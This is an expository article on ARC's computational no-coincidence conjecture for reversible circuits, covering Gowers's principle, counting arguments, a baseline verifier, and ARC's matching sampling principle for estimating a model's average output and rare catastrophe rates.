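# Averaging over random circuits rather than over inputs in the no-coincidence conjecture

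## What the conjecture says and what it averages over

The computational no-coincidence conjecture, in theoretical computer science, concerns logic circuits that have an extremely improbable property. It states that every such circuit has a short piece of evidence that points to a reason for the property, while almost no random circuit has such evidence. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the theory of AI alignment, formulated the conjecture in 2023 and first published it in February 2025, in the post *A computational no-coincidence principle*. ARC said at the time that it had not worked on the conjecture directly for a while.

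ARC's interest in circuits comes from neural networks. A trained network makes far smaller errors on its training data than a random network would, and ARC wants to find the structure inside the network that explains this. ARC writes that it might lose faith that such explanations exist and change its research direction if the conjecture turned out to be false.

Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has put most of its effort into the related problem of estimating a network's average output from its structure at least as well as one could by running the network on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes this problem. The idea behind the conjecture remains in ARC's programme. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by a staff member, lists it among the oldest parts of the agenda and says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial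 case of identifying structure and using it.

### Gowers's principle

The conjecture is an attempt to make precise an informal idea of the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, asked why mathematicians hold firm beliefs about statements that nobody has proved. One of his examples is the belief that π is normal, meaning that every sequence of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in a random string (each digit a tenth of the time, each pair a hundredth, and so on). When Gowers wrote, nobody had proved this, or even ruled out that all the digits of π are 0 or 1 from some point on.

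Even without a proof, mathematicians believe that the digits of π have no bias, partly because the first 62.8 trillion digits show no sign of a pattern. Gowers gives a further argument in two steps. First, if the digits had a bias, there would have to be a reason for it. Second, almost all the reasons he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits. The first step rests on what he calls the no-coincidence principle, which says that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is always a reason behind it.

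He is less sure of the second step, because reasons can be strange. The number e raised to the power π√163 begins 262537412640768743.999999999999, which looks like a whole number, but the next digits are 25. Someone who knew no number theory would attribute the nines to chance or assume that they go on forever. But there is a reason that explains both why the twelve nines appear and why they stop.

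A "reason" in this sense need not be a proof. In ARC's hypothetical example, the digit 3 makes up 11 per cent of the digits of π instead of 10. There should then be something one mathematician could tell another that would make the excess seem natural. ARC's real example is Chebyshev's bias, the fact that primes leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes leaving remainder 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic argument that makes the bias plausible without proving it. The only proof ARC could point to assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

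π is a fixed number that either is or is not normal, so it is unclear in what sense its failing to be normal could be improbable. To explain this, Gowers took five consecutive digits from the middle of 2^1200, added them to 1,000,000 and got 1,006,441. Before checking, he was happy to say that this number had about a 7 per cent chance of being prime, because about 7 per cent of the numbers in that range are. The judgement made sense because he treated the number as a typical member of a class. Calling a fact about a fixed object a coincidence likewise requires a class of comparable objects in which the fact is rare. ARC's conjecture is about circuits, and it uses a distribution of random circuits as the class.

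### Reversible circuits

A circuit passes a string of input bits along wires through a series of gates, each of which acts on a few bits. A gate is reversible when different inputs always give different outputs, so that the input can be worked out from the output. The NOT gate, which flips a single bit, is reversible, but the AND gate is not, because it outputs 0 on three of its four possible inputs. The Toffoli gate, a standard reversible gate on three bits, flips the third bit if the first two are both 1 and otherwise changes nothing.

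A circuit made only of reversible gates is itself reversible, because running the inverse of each gate in reverse order undoes it (*Two combinatorial MA-complete problems*, 2020, appendix). A reversible circuit on 3n bits therefore permutes the 2³ⁿ possible strings, so each string is the output for exactly one input. Requiring reversibility limits computing power little, because any ordinary circuit can be made reversible using some spare bits set to 0, with only a proportional increase in the number of gates.

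### Certificates and verifiers

In complexity theory, the study of how much effort computations take, an algorithm counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Gowers illustrates the classes NP and coNP with the factorisation problem of deciding whether a large number N has a factor greater than 1 and smaller than k. Finding such a factor may be very hard, but anyone who knows one can write it down, and a doubter can check it by division. The factor is a certificate that the answer is yes, and the checking procedure is a verifier. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers all have short certificates that a polynomial-time verifier can check.

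coNP is the class of problems whose no answers have such certificates. The factor question happens to belong to both classes, because a complete list of N's prime factors shows at once when none of them is below k. That is unusual. For most natural problems in NP nobody knows a short way of certifying a no, and Gowers describes the equality of NP and coNP as an extraordinary consequence.

In both classes, no certificate can make the verifier accept a false answer, though a bad certificate may make it fail to accept a true one. ARC's conjecture keeps the certificates and the fast verifier but allows the verifier to accept some false answers.

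### The property and the statement

For a reversible circuit C on 3n bits, a hit is an input ending in n zeros that C maps to an output also ending in n zeros. C has property P if it has no hits.

There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. For n = 100 that is about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, so nobody can establish P by trying them all. Anyone who already has a hit can refute P by running the circuit once. The March 2025 post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that deciding whether a circuit has P is therefore in coNP. Nobody has an equally simple way to certify that a circuit has no hits. Hits are to be expected, because a permutation picked at random would almost certainly have an enormous number of them.

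Some circuits nevertheless have P. ARC's example is a circuit of 3n NOT gates side by side, which negates every bit. If an input ends in n zeros, the output ends in n ones, so there can be no hit. A verifier could check this by looking at the gates, without running the circuit. The reason is slightly better hidden in a circuit that puts the bits through a long scramble, undoes the scramble gate by gate in reverse order, and then negates every bit. This circuit computes the same function. A certificate could specify the layer at which the undoing begins, and the verifier could pair off the gates on either side of that layer, working outwards.

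According to the conjecture, such reasons always exist and a single verifier can recognise them all. In full, the conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V that takes a reversible circuit C on 3n bits and a certificate π (a bit string, not the number) and satisfies two conditions.

- Completeness clause: every reversible circuit C that has property P has a certificate π, of length polynomial in the size of C, with which V accepts C.
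- Soundness clause: for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, there is no such certificate.

Either clause alone would be trivial, because an algorithm could satisfy the first by accepting everything or the second by rejecting everything. The difficulty is finding one algorithm that accepts every circuit that has P and rejects almost all others. ARC suspects that the certificates can be barely longer than a description of the circuit itself.

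V may accept a circuit that has hits, provided this does not happen for too many random circuits, so acceptance does not prove P. ARC gives an example to show that such mistakes are unavoidable. In the example, circuits leave the first n bits untouched and scramble the remaining 2n with no discernible pattern. Whether there is a hit depends only on the scrambled part, which has 2ⁿ relevant inputs instead of 2²ⁿ. Each has a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ of producing an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is roughly 1/e, so about 37 per cent of these circuits have P, and V must accept all of them. The untouched bits seem to be the only feature a certificate could describe, so ARC concludes that they ought to be enough for acceptance. But then V also accepts the other 63 per cent, which have hits. The soundness clause allows this because circuits with n untouched bits are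 very rare among random ones.

### What counts as a random circuit

The soundness clause has a definite meaning only once we specify how to draw a circuit at random. ARC uses circuits with n² layers, each containing n gates with three input bits and three output bits. In each layer, the 3n wires are randomly divided among the gates, three per gate. Each gate is chosen uniformly at random from the 8! = 40,320 permutations of the eight three-bit strings. For n = 100, the circuit has 10,000 layers and a million gates.

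ARC doubts that the details matter much, so long as the circuits are deep enough to mix the bits thoroughly, but the choice of gates still matters somewhat. A random circuit made only of Toffoli gates, with no spare bits set to 1, would always map the all-zeros string to itself. That is a hit, so no such circuit could have P, and the conjecture would be vacuously true. Choosing gates from all 40,320 permutations of three-bit strings avoids this problem because most of them move 000.

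### Three different quantifiers

The words "all" and "99 per cent" apply to three different collections here, and much confusion about the conjecture comes from running them together.

Property P is defined over all 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, without averaging over them, so a single hit violates it. If someone altered the negating circuit so that one of those inputs became a hit, the new circuit would behave correctly on practically every input anyone could try, but it would still lack P.

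The completeness clause applies to all circuits that have P, regardless of the random distribution. This includes circuits that a random draw would never produce, such as those carefully designed to hide why they have no hits. A finite number of exceptions would not matter, since V could include a list of them. But showing that every candidate for V fails on infinitely many circuits with P would refute the conjecture, however atypical those circuits are.

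Only the soundness clause is an average, taken over random circuits. It limits how often V accepts a circuit that lacks P. If V were required never to accept such a circuit, the conjecture would amount to the claim that NP equals coNP.

Strictly, the 99 per cent refers to all random circuits, including any with P. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* restates the clause to cover only random circuits for which P is false. The two versions can differ when n is tiny. For n = 1, ARC's recipe yields a single random gate on three bits, and P requires the gate to map the four strings ending in 0 to the four strings ending in 1. Of the 40,320 permutations, 4! × 4! = 576 do this, or one in 70. V must accept all of these, which is more than the 1 per cent it is allowed to accept, so ARC's version is false here, though the amended version can still be true. Jacob Hilton of ARC replied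 that the versions are equivalent if the share of random circuits with P shrinks towards zero as n grows. He thinks this very likely, and adds that otherwise P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

The conjecture guarantees a certificate for every circuit with property P, and a more serious misunderstanding is that it does so only for most circuits. A reader could get this impression from the introduction to *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025). It first presents the conjecture as a claim that short explanations should exist for random circuits, with a small rate of false positives, and as a way to measure the "average case ability" of methods that look inside a model. This could be taken to mean that a typical random circuit has an explanation, or that explanations exist for typical circuits with P. Later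 in the same paragraph, Dunbar and Aaronson state precisely that an acceptable explanation always exists when P is true, and that none exists for 99 per cent of random circuits. They keep this division when they propose a counterpart for neural networks.

The 99 per cent therefore refers to circuits that have no certificate. A verifier that accepted certificates for only 99 of every 100 circuits with P would fail the completeness clause, even if it never accepted one for a circuit without P.

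## The case for averaging over circuits

A given circuit either has property P or lacks it, so P can be a coincidence only relative to a distribution of circuits. ARC uses the distribution of random reversible circuits from the soundness clause, and a circuit drawn from it would almost never have P.

Measuring how unusual P is requires averaging over circuits, to find what share of them have no hits. An average over the inputs of a single circuit would barely distinguish a circuit with P from a typical one. In a typical circuit, about one in 2ⁿ of the inputs ending in n zeros is a hit, while a circuit with P has no hits. For n = 100, the two circuits therefore differ on only about one such input in 10³⁰.

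### How unlikely P is

To estimate that share, ARC treats a random reversible circuit as a random permutation of the 2³ⁿ strings. This assumption has some support. Gretta, He and Pelecanos proved in *More Efficient Approximate k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* that such circuits scramble small sets of inputs almost as a random permutation would.

Take one input that ends in n zeros. Under a random permutation its output is equally likely to be any string, and one string in 2ⁿ ends in n zeros. The input is therefore a hit with chance 2⁻ⁿ and fails to be one with chance 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs. If they behave independently, the chance that none of them is a hit is

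(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

The approximation works because (1 − 1/m)^m is close to 1/e when m is large. Here m is 2ⁿ and the exponent is m × m, so the result is about (1/e)^m. The inputs are not quite independent, because two inputs of a permutation cannot share an output. An exact count lowers the chance by a further factor of about e, which is too little to matter.

For n = 10, a random permutation has 1,024 hits on average, and the chance of none is about 2^−1,477. For n = 20, it has about a million hits on average, and the chance of none is about 2^−1,512,775.

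The share of real circuits that have P must be far larger than the second figure. At n = 20 there are only about 2^186,136 circuits of ARC's kind, so the share would exceed that figure by a wide margin even if only one circuit had P. ARC acknowledges this and gives the circuit that negates every bit as an example with P.

Other examples are much more common. Suppose one of the last n input bits passes through the whole circuit without mixing with any other bit, and comes out negated on one of the last n output wires. That bit starts as 0 and ends as 1, so the circuit has no hits, whatever happens to the other bits. Of the 40,320 possible gates, 3,456 (3 in 35) pass a given input bit to one of their three output wires, either unchanged or negated. A bit must get through n² layers this way, so at n = 20 the chance that it does is (3/35)^400, or about 2^−1,418. There are twenty such bits, and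 about one in six of those that get through ends up negated on one of the last n output wires, so the chance that a circuit has no hits for this reason is about 2^−1,416.

This is still a tiny share, but it is more than 2^1,500,000 times the estimate for random permutations. So e^(−2ⁿ) estimates the share of circuits that would have P by chance if nothing in their structure favoured it, not the share that actually have it.

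### Counting the circuits

The completeness clause covers every circuit with P, and there are so many circuits that some could have P by luck even if the chance for each one is very small. The expected number of such circuits is that chance multiplied by the total number of circuits.

Each layer can group its 3n wires into threes in (3n)!/(6ⁿ × n!) ways, and each of its n gates can be any of the 40,320. For n = 20 this gives about 2^465 possible layers, and 400 layers give 2^186,136 circuits. Including the order in which the gates are listed and the order of the wires entering each gate would give 2^231,247, but this counts each circuit many times. For n = 10 the corresponding numbers are 2^21,306 and 2^26,070. The table uses the smaller counts.

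| n | Chance of P by luck | Number of circuits | Expected number with P by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2^−1,477 | 2^21,306 | 2^19,829 |
| 15 | 2^−47,274 | 2^75,769 | 2^28,495 |
| 16 | 2^−94,548 | 2^92,705 | 2^−1,844 |
| 20 | 2^−1,512,775 | 2^186,136 | 2^−1,326,639 |

The argument fails at n = 10, where an enormous number of circuits should satisfy P by chance, and there is no reason to expect each of them to have a short explanation. This changes at n = 16, because the number of bits needed to describe a circuit grows only a little faster than n³, while the number of hits that must not occur doubles each time n increases by 1. Summed over all n ≥ 16, the expected number of circuits that satisfy P by chance is only about 2^−1,844.

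The failure at small n doesn't undermine the conjecture, because for n up to 15 there are at most 2³⁰ relevant inputs, about a billion, and the verifier V can try them all. Circuits much bigger than ARC's are more numerous, so some could satisfy P by chance once they had roughly 2ⁿ gates. But V's running time is allowed to grow as a fixed power of the circuit's size, so V would have time to try all 2²ⁿ relevant inputs for a circuit that big.

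None of this rules out a circuit that has P by chance, because the expected number of 2^−1,326,639 was calculated for random permutations, and the circuits are fixed objects. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because it expects that nobody can strictly rule out such a circuit. ARC argues that one would be as outrageous a coincidence as a bias in the digits of π.

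### Bits of selection

Jacob Hilton of ARC stated the general rule behind this count in reply to a sceptic, who had objected that mathematics is full of arbitrary facts that are true for no particular reason. Hilton agreed that many such facts need no explanation. Suppose it takes 10 bits to specify a statement of some kind, so that there are 1,024 such statements, and each should have a 1 per cent chance of being true. About ten of them should then be true by chance, and these need no explanation. An explanation is needed when far more of the statements are true than chance predicts. In general, if someone used k bits to pick out a statement, and the statement had a chance far below 2^−k of being true, its truth needs explaining.

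At n = 20, specifying one circuit takes 186,136 bits, so there are about 2^186,136 circuits to choose from. The probability that a given circuit has P by luck is about 2^-1,512,775, so even a search through all the circuits would almost certainly not find one that does.

Gowers deals with the same problem differently, by restricting his principle to sufficiently natural statements. He connects naturalness with how far one can formulate a statement without using particular constants. Hilton's rule counts the length of the statement, so it needs no judgement of naturalness. It gives a sensible answer for the twelve nines in e^(π√163). The probability of getting them by chance is 10⁻¹², or about 40 bits, and picking 163 out of the first thousand whole numbers takes about 10 bits. The remaining 30 bits need an explanation, which number theory provides.

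Bits can also measure how good a reason is. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* adds the surprise in an explanation (how many things had to work out for no apparent reason) to the surprise that remains given the explanation. Its worked example is a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, the total is 256 bits. The observation that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three times in four on random inputs, contains 1 bit of surprise and reduces the total to about 107. The observation that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other contains 23 bits and leaves no remaining surprise, since the OR of anything with its negation is TRUE.

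The same accounting works for P. At n = 20, P without any explanation is a surprise of about 1.5 million bits. If the explanation is that a bit gets through unmixed and comes out negated, each of the 400 layers adds about 3.5 bits of surprise, because one of its gates happened to pass the bit on. The total is about 1,400 bits, since P is certain given this explanation. Hence a circuit with P is far more likely to have it for such a reason than by luck. This holds even at n = 10, where luck is possible, because the chance of an unmixed bit is about 2^−354 and the chance of P by luck is about 2^−1,477. ARC examined small circuits with P and found the reason immediately evident. That agrees with the calculation, but it concerns typical circuits with P, and the completeness clause also covers atypical ones.

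ARC fully settled the question in one simpler setting. Hilton describes graphs with three groups of n vertices, where each possible edge between different groups is present with probability about 1/√n. Such a graph has about n^1.5 triangles on average, with a standard deviation of about n^0.75. A graph with noticeably more than n^1.75 triangles is therefore more than n standard deviations above the average. If the number of triangles followed a bell curve, a count that high would be so unlikely that one would not expect it in any of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs. ARC applies the same standard to P.

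The no-coincidence principle has been proved for these graphs. One verifier accepts every sufficiently large graph with this many triangles when given a suitable certificate, and the probability that some certificate makes it accept a random graph tends to zero. The verifier must run in time linear in the number of edges, since with more time it could just count the triangles. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to permanents, which are sums of products of the entries of a matrix. ARC concluded that these settings were not rich enough to be interesting and moved on to circuits. The theorem shows that the counting standard can pick out cases where reasons always exist, but the workings of a circuit can be much more obscure than those of a graph.

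### What one per cent of false alarms permits

If a circuit does not have P by chance, it must have P because of some structure, which V has to recognise. The soundness clause makes this easier by letting V accept up to 1 per cent of random circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson point out that far fewer than 1 per cent of random circuits have P, so almost all of that 1 per cent can be false positives.

V can therefore accept a circuit because of structure that merely could produce P, such as the n untouched bits in ARC's example, which raise the estimated chance of P from e^(−2ⁿ) to about 1/e. Gowers describes a similar change of estimate in number theory. A crude random model makes each number m prime with a chance of 1/log m, which would give as many even primes as odd ones. A better model first discards numbers with small divisors and raises the chance for the others. According to Gowers, the better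 model implies that multiples of 3 are sums of two primes in about twice as many ways as other even numbers, and its predictions match the tables remarkably well. In both cases, noticing a feature changes the estimate without a proof.

V must accept some circuits on much weaker grounds than n untouched bits. Suppose a circuit leaves only k of its first n bits untouched and scrambles the rest. The scrambled part then has 2^(2n−k) relevant inputs and 2^(n−k) hits on average, so the chance of no hits is about e^(−2^(n−k)). With n = 20 and k = 4, the average is 65,536 hits and the chance of none is about 2^−94,548. But there are more than 2^165,000 ways to scramble the other 56 bits, so if the scrambled parts behave like random permutations, more than 2^70,000 of these circuits have P by luck.

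The lucky circuits seem to differ from the others only in having no hits, which nobody knows how to certify in general. A verifier that recognises circuits by their structure would have to accept practically every circuit with four untouched bits, including the vast majority that have about a million hits each. A random gate has only a 1 in 70 chance of leaving a given bit untouched, and the chance that the bit stays untouched through 400 layers is about 2^−2,452, so these false alarms make up almost none of the 1 per cent of random circuits that the verifier may accept.

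This also shows that the count over circuits rules out luck only in circuits with no structure at all. A circuit with some structure can still satisfy the conjecture's property partly by luck, and a certificate then needs to describe only the structure that made that coincidence possible.

### A baseline verifier

ARC's statement of the conjecture does not propose a V, but the 1 per cent allowance makes a simple one possible. Let L be the number of bits needed to specify one circuit of ARC's kind, which is 186,136 when n = 20. The verifier accepts a circuit if the certificate is one of the following.

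- A proof, in some fixed formal system, that the circuit has no hits.
- A description at least 8 bits shorter than L, from which a fixed program rebuilds the circuit within a polynomial time limit.

The second rule accepts any circuit, regardless of its hits, that is slightly easier to describe than a random circuit should be, provided that the description can be unpacked quickly. V can accept all circuits that lack ARC's layout of n² layers without a further rule, because the random draw never produces them.

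This verifier satisfies the soundness clause. There are fewer than 2^(L−7) bit strings of length L − 8 or less, and each unpacks to at most one circuit, whatever the unpacking program does. So at most one circuit in 128, or under 0.8 per cent, can have such a description. The first rule adds only circuits that have P, and for all but the smallest n these are rare enough to fit into the remaining 0.2 per cent.

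The open question is whether the verifier satisfies the completeness clause. It accepts the familiar examples. A circuit that scrambles its bits, undoes the scramble and then negates everything has a short proof, and its description needs only about half of L because the scramble determines how to undo it. The circuits with four untouched bits that have P by chance probably have no short proof, but the second rule accepts them because each untouched bit shortens the description by more than 2,000 bits.

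Disguising a circuit does not necessarily prevent the second rule from accepting it either. Suppose someone takes a simple circuit with P and rewrites it with a fast program that makes random choices, so that nobody can recognise the original. The certificate can consist of the original circuit and a record of the choices. The second rule then accepts the disguised circuit, as long as the certificate takes up at least 8 bits fewer than L. The rule could still fail to accept a circuit if the disguise used more random choices than this limit allows.

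If time were unlimited, every circuit with P would have a short enough description. A program could test all the circuits of a given size in a fixed order, each on every relevant input, and keep a numbered list of those without hits. A circuit's number on the list would then be enough to describe it. If no more than one circuit in 512 has P, this number is at least 8 bits shorter than L. But at n = 20 the program would have to test up to 2^186,136 circuits on 2⁴⁰ inputs each, so this description is useless to a verifier that has to run in polynomial time.

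The conjecture would therefore follow if every circuit with P had either a short proof or a description that saves 8 bits and unpacks within some fixed polynomial time. Saving 8 bits out of 186,136 is very little, and the structures considered so far save hundreds of times as much. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since another verifier might work even if this one failed.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a similar idea in its work on estimating a network's average output. *Competing with sampling* suggests that structure implies efficient compression. By this ARC means that if a program has structure that would mislead an estimator, understanding that structure should make it possible to write the program more compactly, in a form that can quickly be turned back into the original. ARC calls a program efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can rebuild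 it in time proportional to its length and then run it. ARC hopes to find an estimator that works for all programs that are not efficiently compressible. Given a program that is, the estimator would receive the compressed version as advice and work on that instead. ARC has not proved that this approach works.

ARC's requirements are stricter than those of the baseline verifier, which accepts a saving of 8 bits and any polynomial running time. ARC also uses the compressed version, whereas the baseline verifier only checks that it exists.

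*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview from the Alignment Research Center, explains why the time limit matters. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, however long it takes to run. The overview calls it a simple exercise to show that any strange property of a model lowers this complexity, and the numbered list of circuits is one instance. The more useful quantity is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string within a given number of steps. The overview's example is AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games without a training set. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are a short description of the whole network, but recovering the network from them means repeating the training. The overview suggests that useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last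 but faster to run.

The baseline verifier also accepts any circuit in which two of the 400 layers are identical, because the repetition shortens the circuit's description by more than 400 bits. The repetition has no obvious bearing on hits, though. If every circuit with P had some such quirk, the conjecture would be true, but its truth wouldn't explain why any circuit has P. ARC concedes that the conjecture is weaker than it would like, because a certificate need not point to any meaningful structure. It thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons.

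## The case for averaging over inputs

An average over inputs describes what one circuit does on a typical input, and anyone who can run the circuit can estimate it. The standard method, Monte Carlo sampling, draws inputs at random, runs the circuit on each and averages the outputs. If a single output has variance Var, the mean of N runs has an expected squared error of Var/N. With 1/ε² runs, the typical error is ε times the standard deviation of a single output. For a circuit that outputs 0 or 1, the standard deviation is at most 1/2, so 10,000 runs give the share of 1s to within about half a percentage point.

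The number of possible inputs does not appear in this formula, so 10,000 runs are as informative about a circuit with 2³⁰⁰ inputs as about one with 2³⁰. The formula also does not depend on how the circuit works. Sampling is therefore very dependable, but for the same reason it cannot test whether explanations exist. Suppose a rough calculation from a circuit's gates suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, and the true figure is 49 per cent. About 10,000 runs will reveal the difference equally well whether it comes from an obvious quirk of the wiring, follows from a deep theorem or has no explanation.

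### Two drafts that failed

The Alignment Research Center tried two simpler properties before settling on P. The first draft of the conjecture was about circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the property was that the circuit always outputs 1. A random function has this property with probability 2^(−2ⁿ), so a circuit that has it looks like an outrageous coincidence.

A verifier for this property needs no certificate. It can run the circuit on ten inputs and accept if all ten outputs are 1. Every circuit that always outputs 1 passes, while a random function passes only one time in 1,024, well within the 1 per cent allowance. The verifier can use the same ten inputs every time. It would then wrongly accept a circuit built to output 1 on those inputs and 0 on all others, but the soundness clause limits mistakes only on random circuits. If random circuits behaved like random functions,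 the draft would have been true whether or not any circuit had an explanation.

Random circuits do not behave like random functions, however. Ordinary gates such as AND lose information. If two inputs produce the same bits on every wire of one layer, they produce the same bits on all later layers too, so the number of distinct patterns can fall from layer to layer but never rise. ARC notes that sufficiently deep layered circuits mostly compute a constant, either 0 or 1, so it is not surprising when one always outputs 1. If more than 1 per cent of random circuits do this, the draft is false, because the verifier would have to accept them all.

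ARC's next draft used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property was that the output is never all zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs and only 2ⁿ possible outputs, so a random function outputs all zeros on about 2ⁿ inputs. A few sampled runs could no longer show whether a circuit had the property, because each run has only a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving all zeros even when the property is false. But random circuits still tended to collapse to constants. A constant circuit has the property unless its output is all zeros, so nearly every collapsed circuit would have had it.

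Reversible gates solve this problem because they never map two inputs to the same output. Property P has the same proportions as the 2n-to-n draft, with 2²ⁿ eligible inputs and one forbidden output ending out of 2ⁿ.

### Searching for a hit

In a typical random reversible circuit, about one eligible input in 2ⁿ is a hit. For n = 40, the circuit has 64,000 gates, and about 1.2 × 10²⁴ inputs end in 40 zeros. Roughly 10¹² of these are hits, and a random search needs about 1.1 × 10¹² runs on average to find one.

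After that many runs, a typical circuit still has a 37 per cent chance of having produced no hit. After five times as many, the chance is below 1 per cent. A verifier with time for 5.5 × 10¹² runs could therefore satisfy both clauses at n = 40 without any certificate, by accepting every circuit that produced no hit. Sampling fails as a general test for P only because the number of runs needed doubles whenever n increases by 1, so the search soon exceeds any polynomial time limit on the verifier.

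Even the long search would not establish P for a particular circuit. If a circuit had a single hit, 5.5 × 10¹² random runs would have only about a 1 in 200 billion chance of finding it, so the verifier would almost certainly accept the circuit.

These figures are for inputs chosen blindly. ARC concedes that a cleverer choice of inputs might make the conjecture trivial, and would want to revise the statement if so.

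### Estimating rare events from structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to averages over inputs in 2025 because an AI system might fail disastrously on inputs too rare for sampling to find. *Competing with sampling* describes a training scheme that uses a catastrophe detector, a program that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. One process searches for a distribution of inputs that makes catastrophes as frequent as possible, while another adjusts the model to make them as rare as possible. Both processes require an estimate of the catastrophe rate. If that rate is one in a billion, a million random runs will probably produce no catastrophes.

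ARC gives an example of how knowing the structure could help. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold together, and each condition holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe rate is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this rate by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating the three conditions' rates separately takes about 3 × 10⁶ runs, and multiplying those rates gives the catastrophe rate.

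The saving depends on the conditions being independent, which three million runs cannot confirm. Suppose one input in a billion triggers all three conditions through a shared cause. Each condition's rate would rise by only 0.1 per cent, too little to notice, but the catastrophe rate would be at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Evidence for independence has to come from the internals of the model and the detector.

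### The matching sampling principle

ARC turned this hope into a general statement, the matching sampling principle (MSP). It concerns a function M, such as a neural network, with parameters θ. M takes a context c and an input x, and the task is to estimate its average output over random x. The MSP states that every architecture M has an estimator G with the following property. For every θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, with which G meets three conditions for every tolerance ε > 0.

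- G takes no longer than a constant multiple of the time needed to run M on 1/ε² inputs.
- On average over random contexts c, the squared error of G is at most ε² times the variance of M's output over x. In symbols, E_c[(G − E_x[M])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M)].
- G is mechanistic, which means roughly that it deduces its estimate from the structure of M.

The bound on the error is exactly the expected squared error of 1/ε² random runs. Two averages appear in it, over contexts and over inputs, but there is no average over θ. (In a variant, ARC also averages over the random choices made in training.)

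ARC's first version had no contexts, so an explanation could satisfy it trivially by stating the average output. With contexts, M has a different average for each c, and the same π must work for all of them. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ averages, too many to list in π. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over c because some contexts may be impossibly hard. For example, M might run c as a computer program on x. An estimator that had to be accurate for every c would then need to estimate the average output of even the most obscure programs, without any advice about them.

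The MSP would be trivial if G didn't have to be mechanistic, because G could just sample. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it illustrates the idea with a function that outputs 0 or 1 on n-bit inputs. Suppose a simple argument from the function's structure suggests an average of 0, and G then runs the function on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because the runs only establish the outputs for those hundred inputs and give no structural reason to expect the same output on the others. The no-coincidence conjecture contains no such informal term, so a proof or refutation would leave less room for dispute.

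ARC believes the MSP because, again, it thinks large discrepancies have causes. For example, a circuit might output 1 on 49 per cent of its inputs, when a simple calculation suggests 50, because different gates reuse the same input. In the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), treating the two brackets as independent gives an average of 1/16, but the true average is 1/8 because both brackets contain x₂. An explanation could include this fact, and G could use it to correct its estimate without running the circuit.

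Another possible cause is that only 10 of the 100 input bits affect the output, and by luck 49 per cent of the 1,024 settings of those bits give a 1. The explanation would then identify the ten bits, and G could try all 1,024 settings. This would give the exact average in about a tenth of the runs that sampling needs just to notice the discrepancy. If G had time for only 512 runs, it could try half the settings and assume that the rest split evenly. Its expected squared error would be about a quarter of that from 512 random runs. Because the advantage is small in cases like this, ARC claims only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general. It expects them to do far better on functions with a lot of structure.

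The strongest argument for averaging over inputs is that nobody has to choose a reference distribution of circuits or networks before asking whether a particular one has an explanation. The MSP covers every θ, however it was produced. Progress is also easy to measure, by comparing an estimator with sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

However, the MSP would not supply the fast verifier that the no-coincidence conjecture requires. Let M output 1 on hits and 0 on all other eligible inputs. For a typical random circuit, the average and variance of M's output are both about 2⁻ⁿ. An estimate of 0 then has a squared error of about 2⁻²ⁿ, which is within the permitted ε² × 2⁻ⁿ as long as ε² is at least 2⁻ⁿ. For a circuit with P, an estimate of 0 is exactly right. G can therefore answer 0 for both kinds of circuit and still meet the accuracy condition until it has enough time for 2ⁿ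 runs, which is far more than the verifier has.

### Random products

ARC's proven results so far mostly concern versions of the MSP with no parameters θ, where the random context c contains all the detail of the problem. These versions have no hidden structure to point out, so G receives no explanation. The average over c is then an average over random problems, much like the soundness clause's average over random circuits.

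The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers three problems of this kind. In each, M multiplies k simple factors, and G has to estimate the product's average over x.

- **Half-spaces.** The context is a list of k random directions in n-dimensional space. The task is to find what share of all directions lie within 90 degrees of every direction on the list. Each factor is 1 or 0, depending on whether x meets one of the k requirements.
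- **Random #3-SAT.** The context is a random logical formula made of k clauses, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", which must all be true. The task is to estimate how many settings of the variables satisfy it. One clause is true for 7/8 of the settings, so a crude estimate of the share is (7/8)^k.
- **Permanents.** The context is a random n × n matrix. Choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, and multiply them. The permanent is the sum of these products over all n! possible choices.

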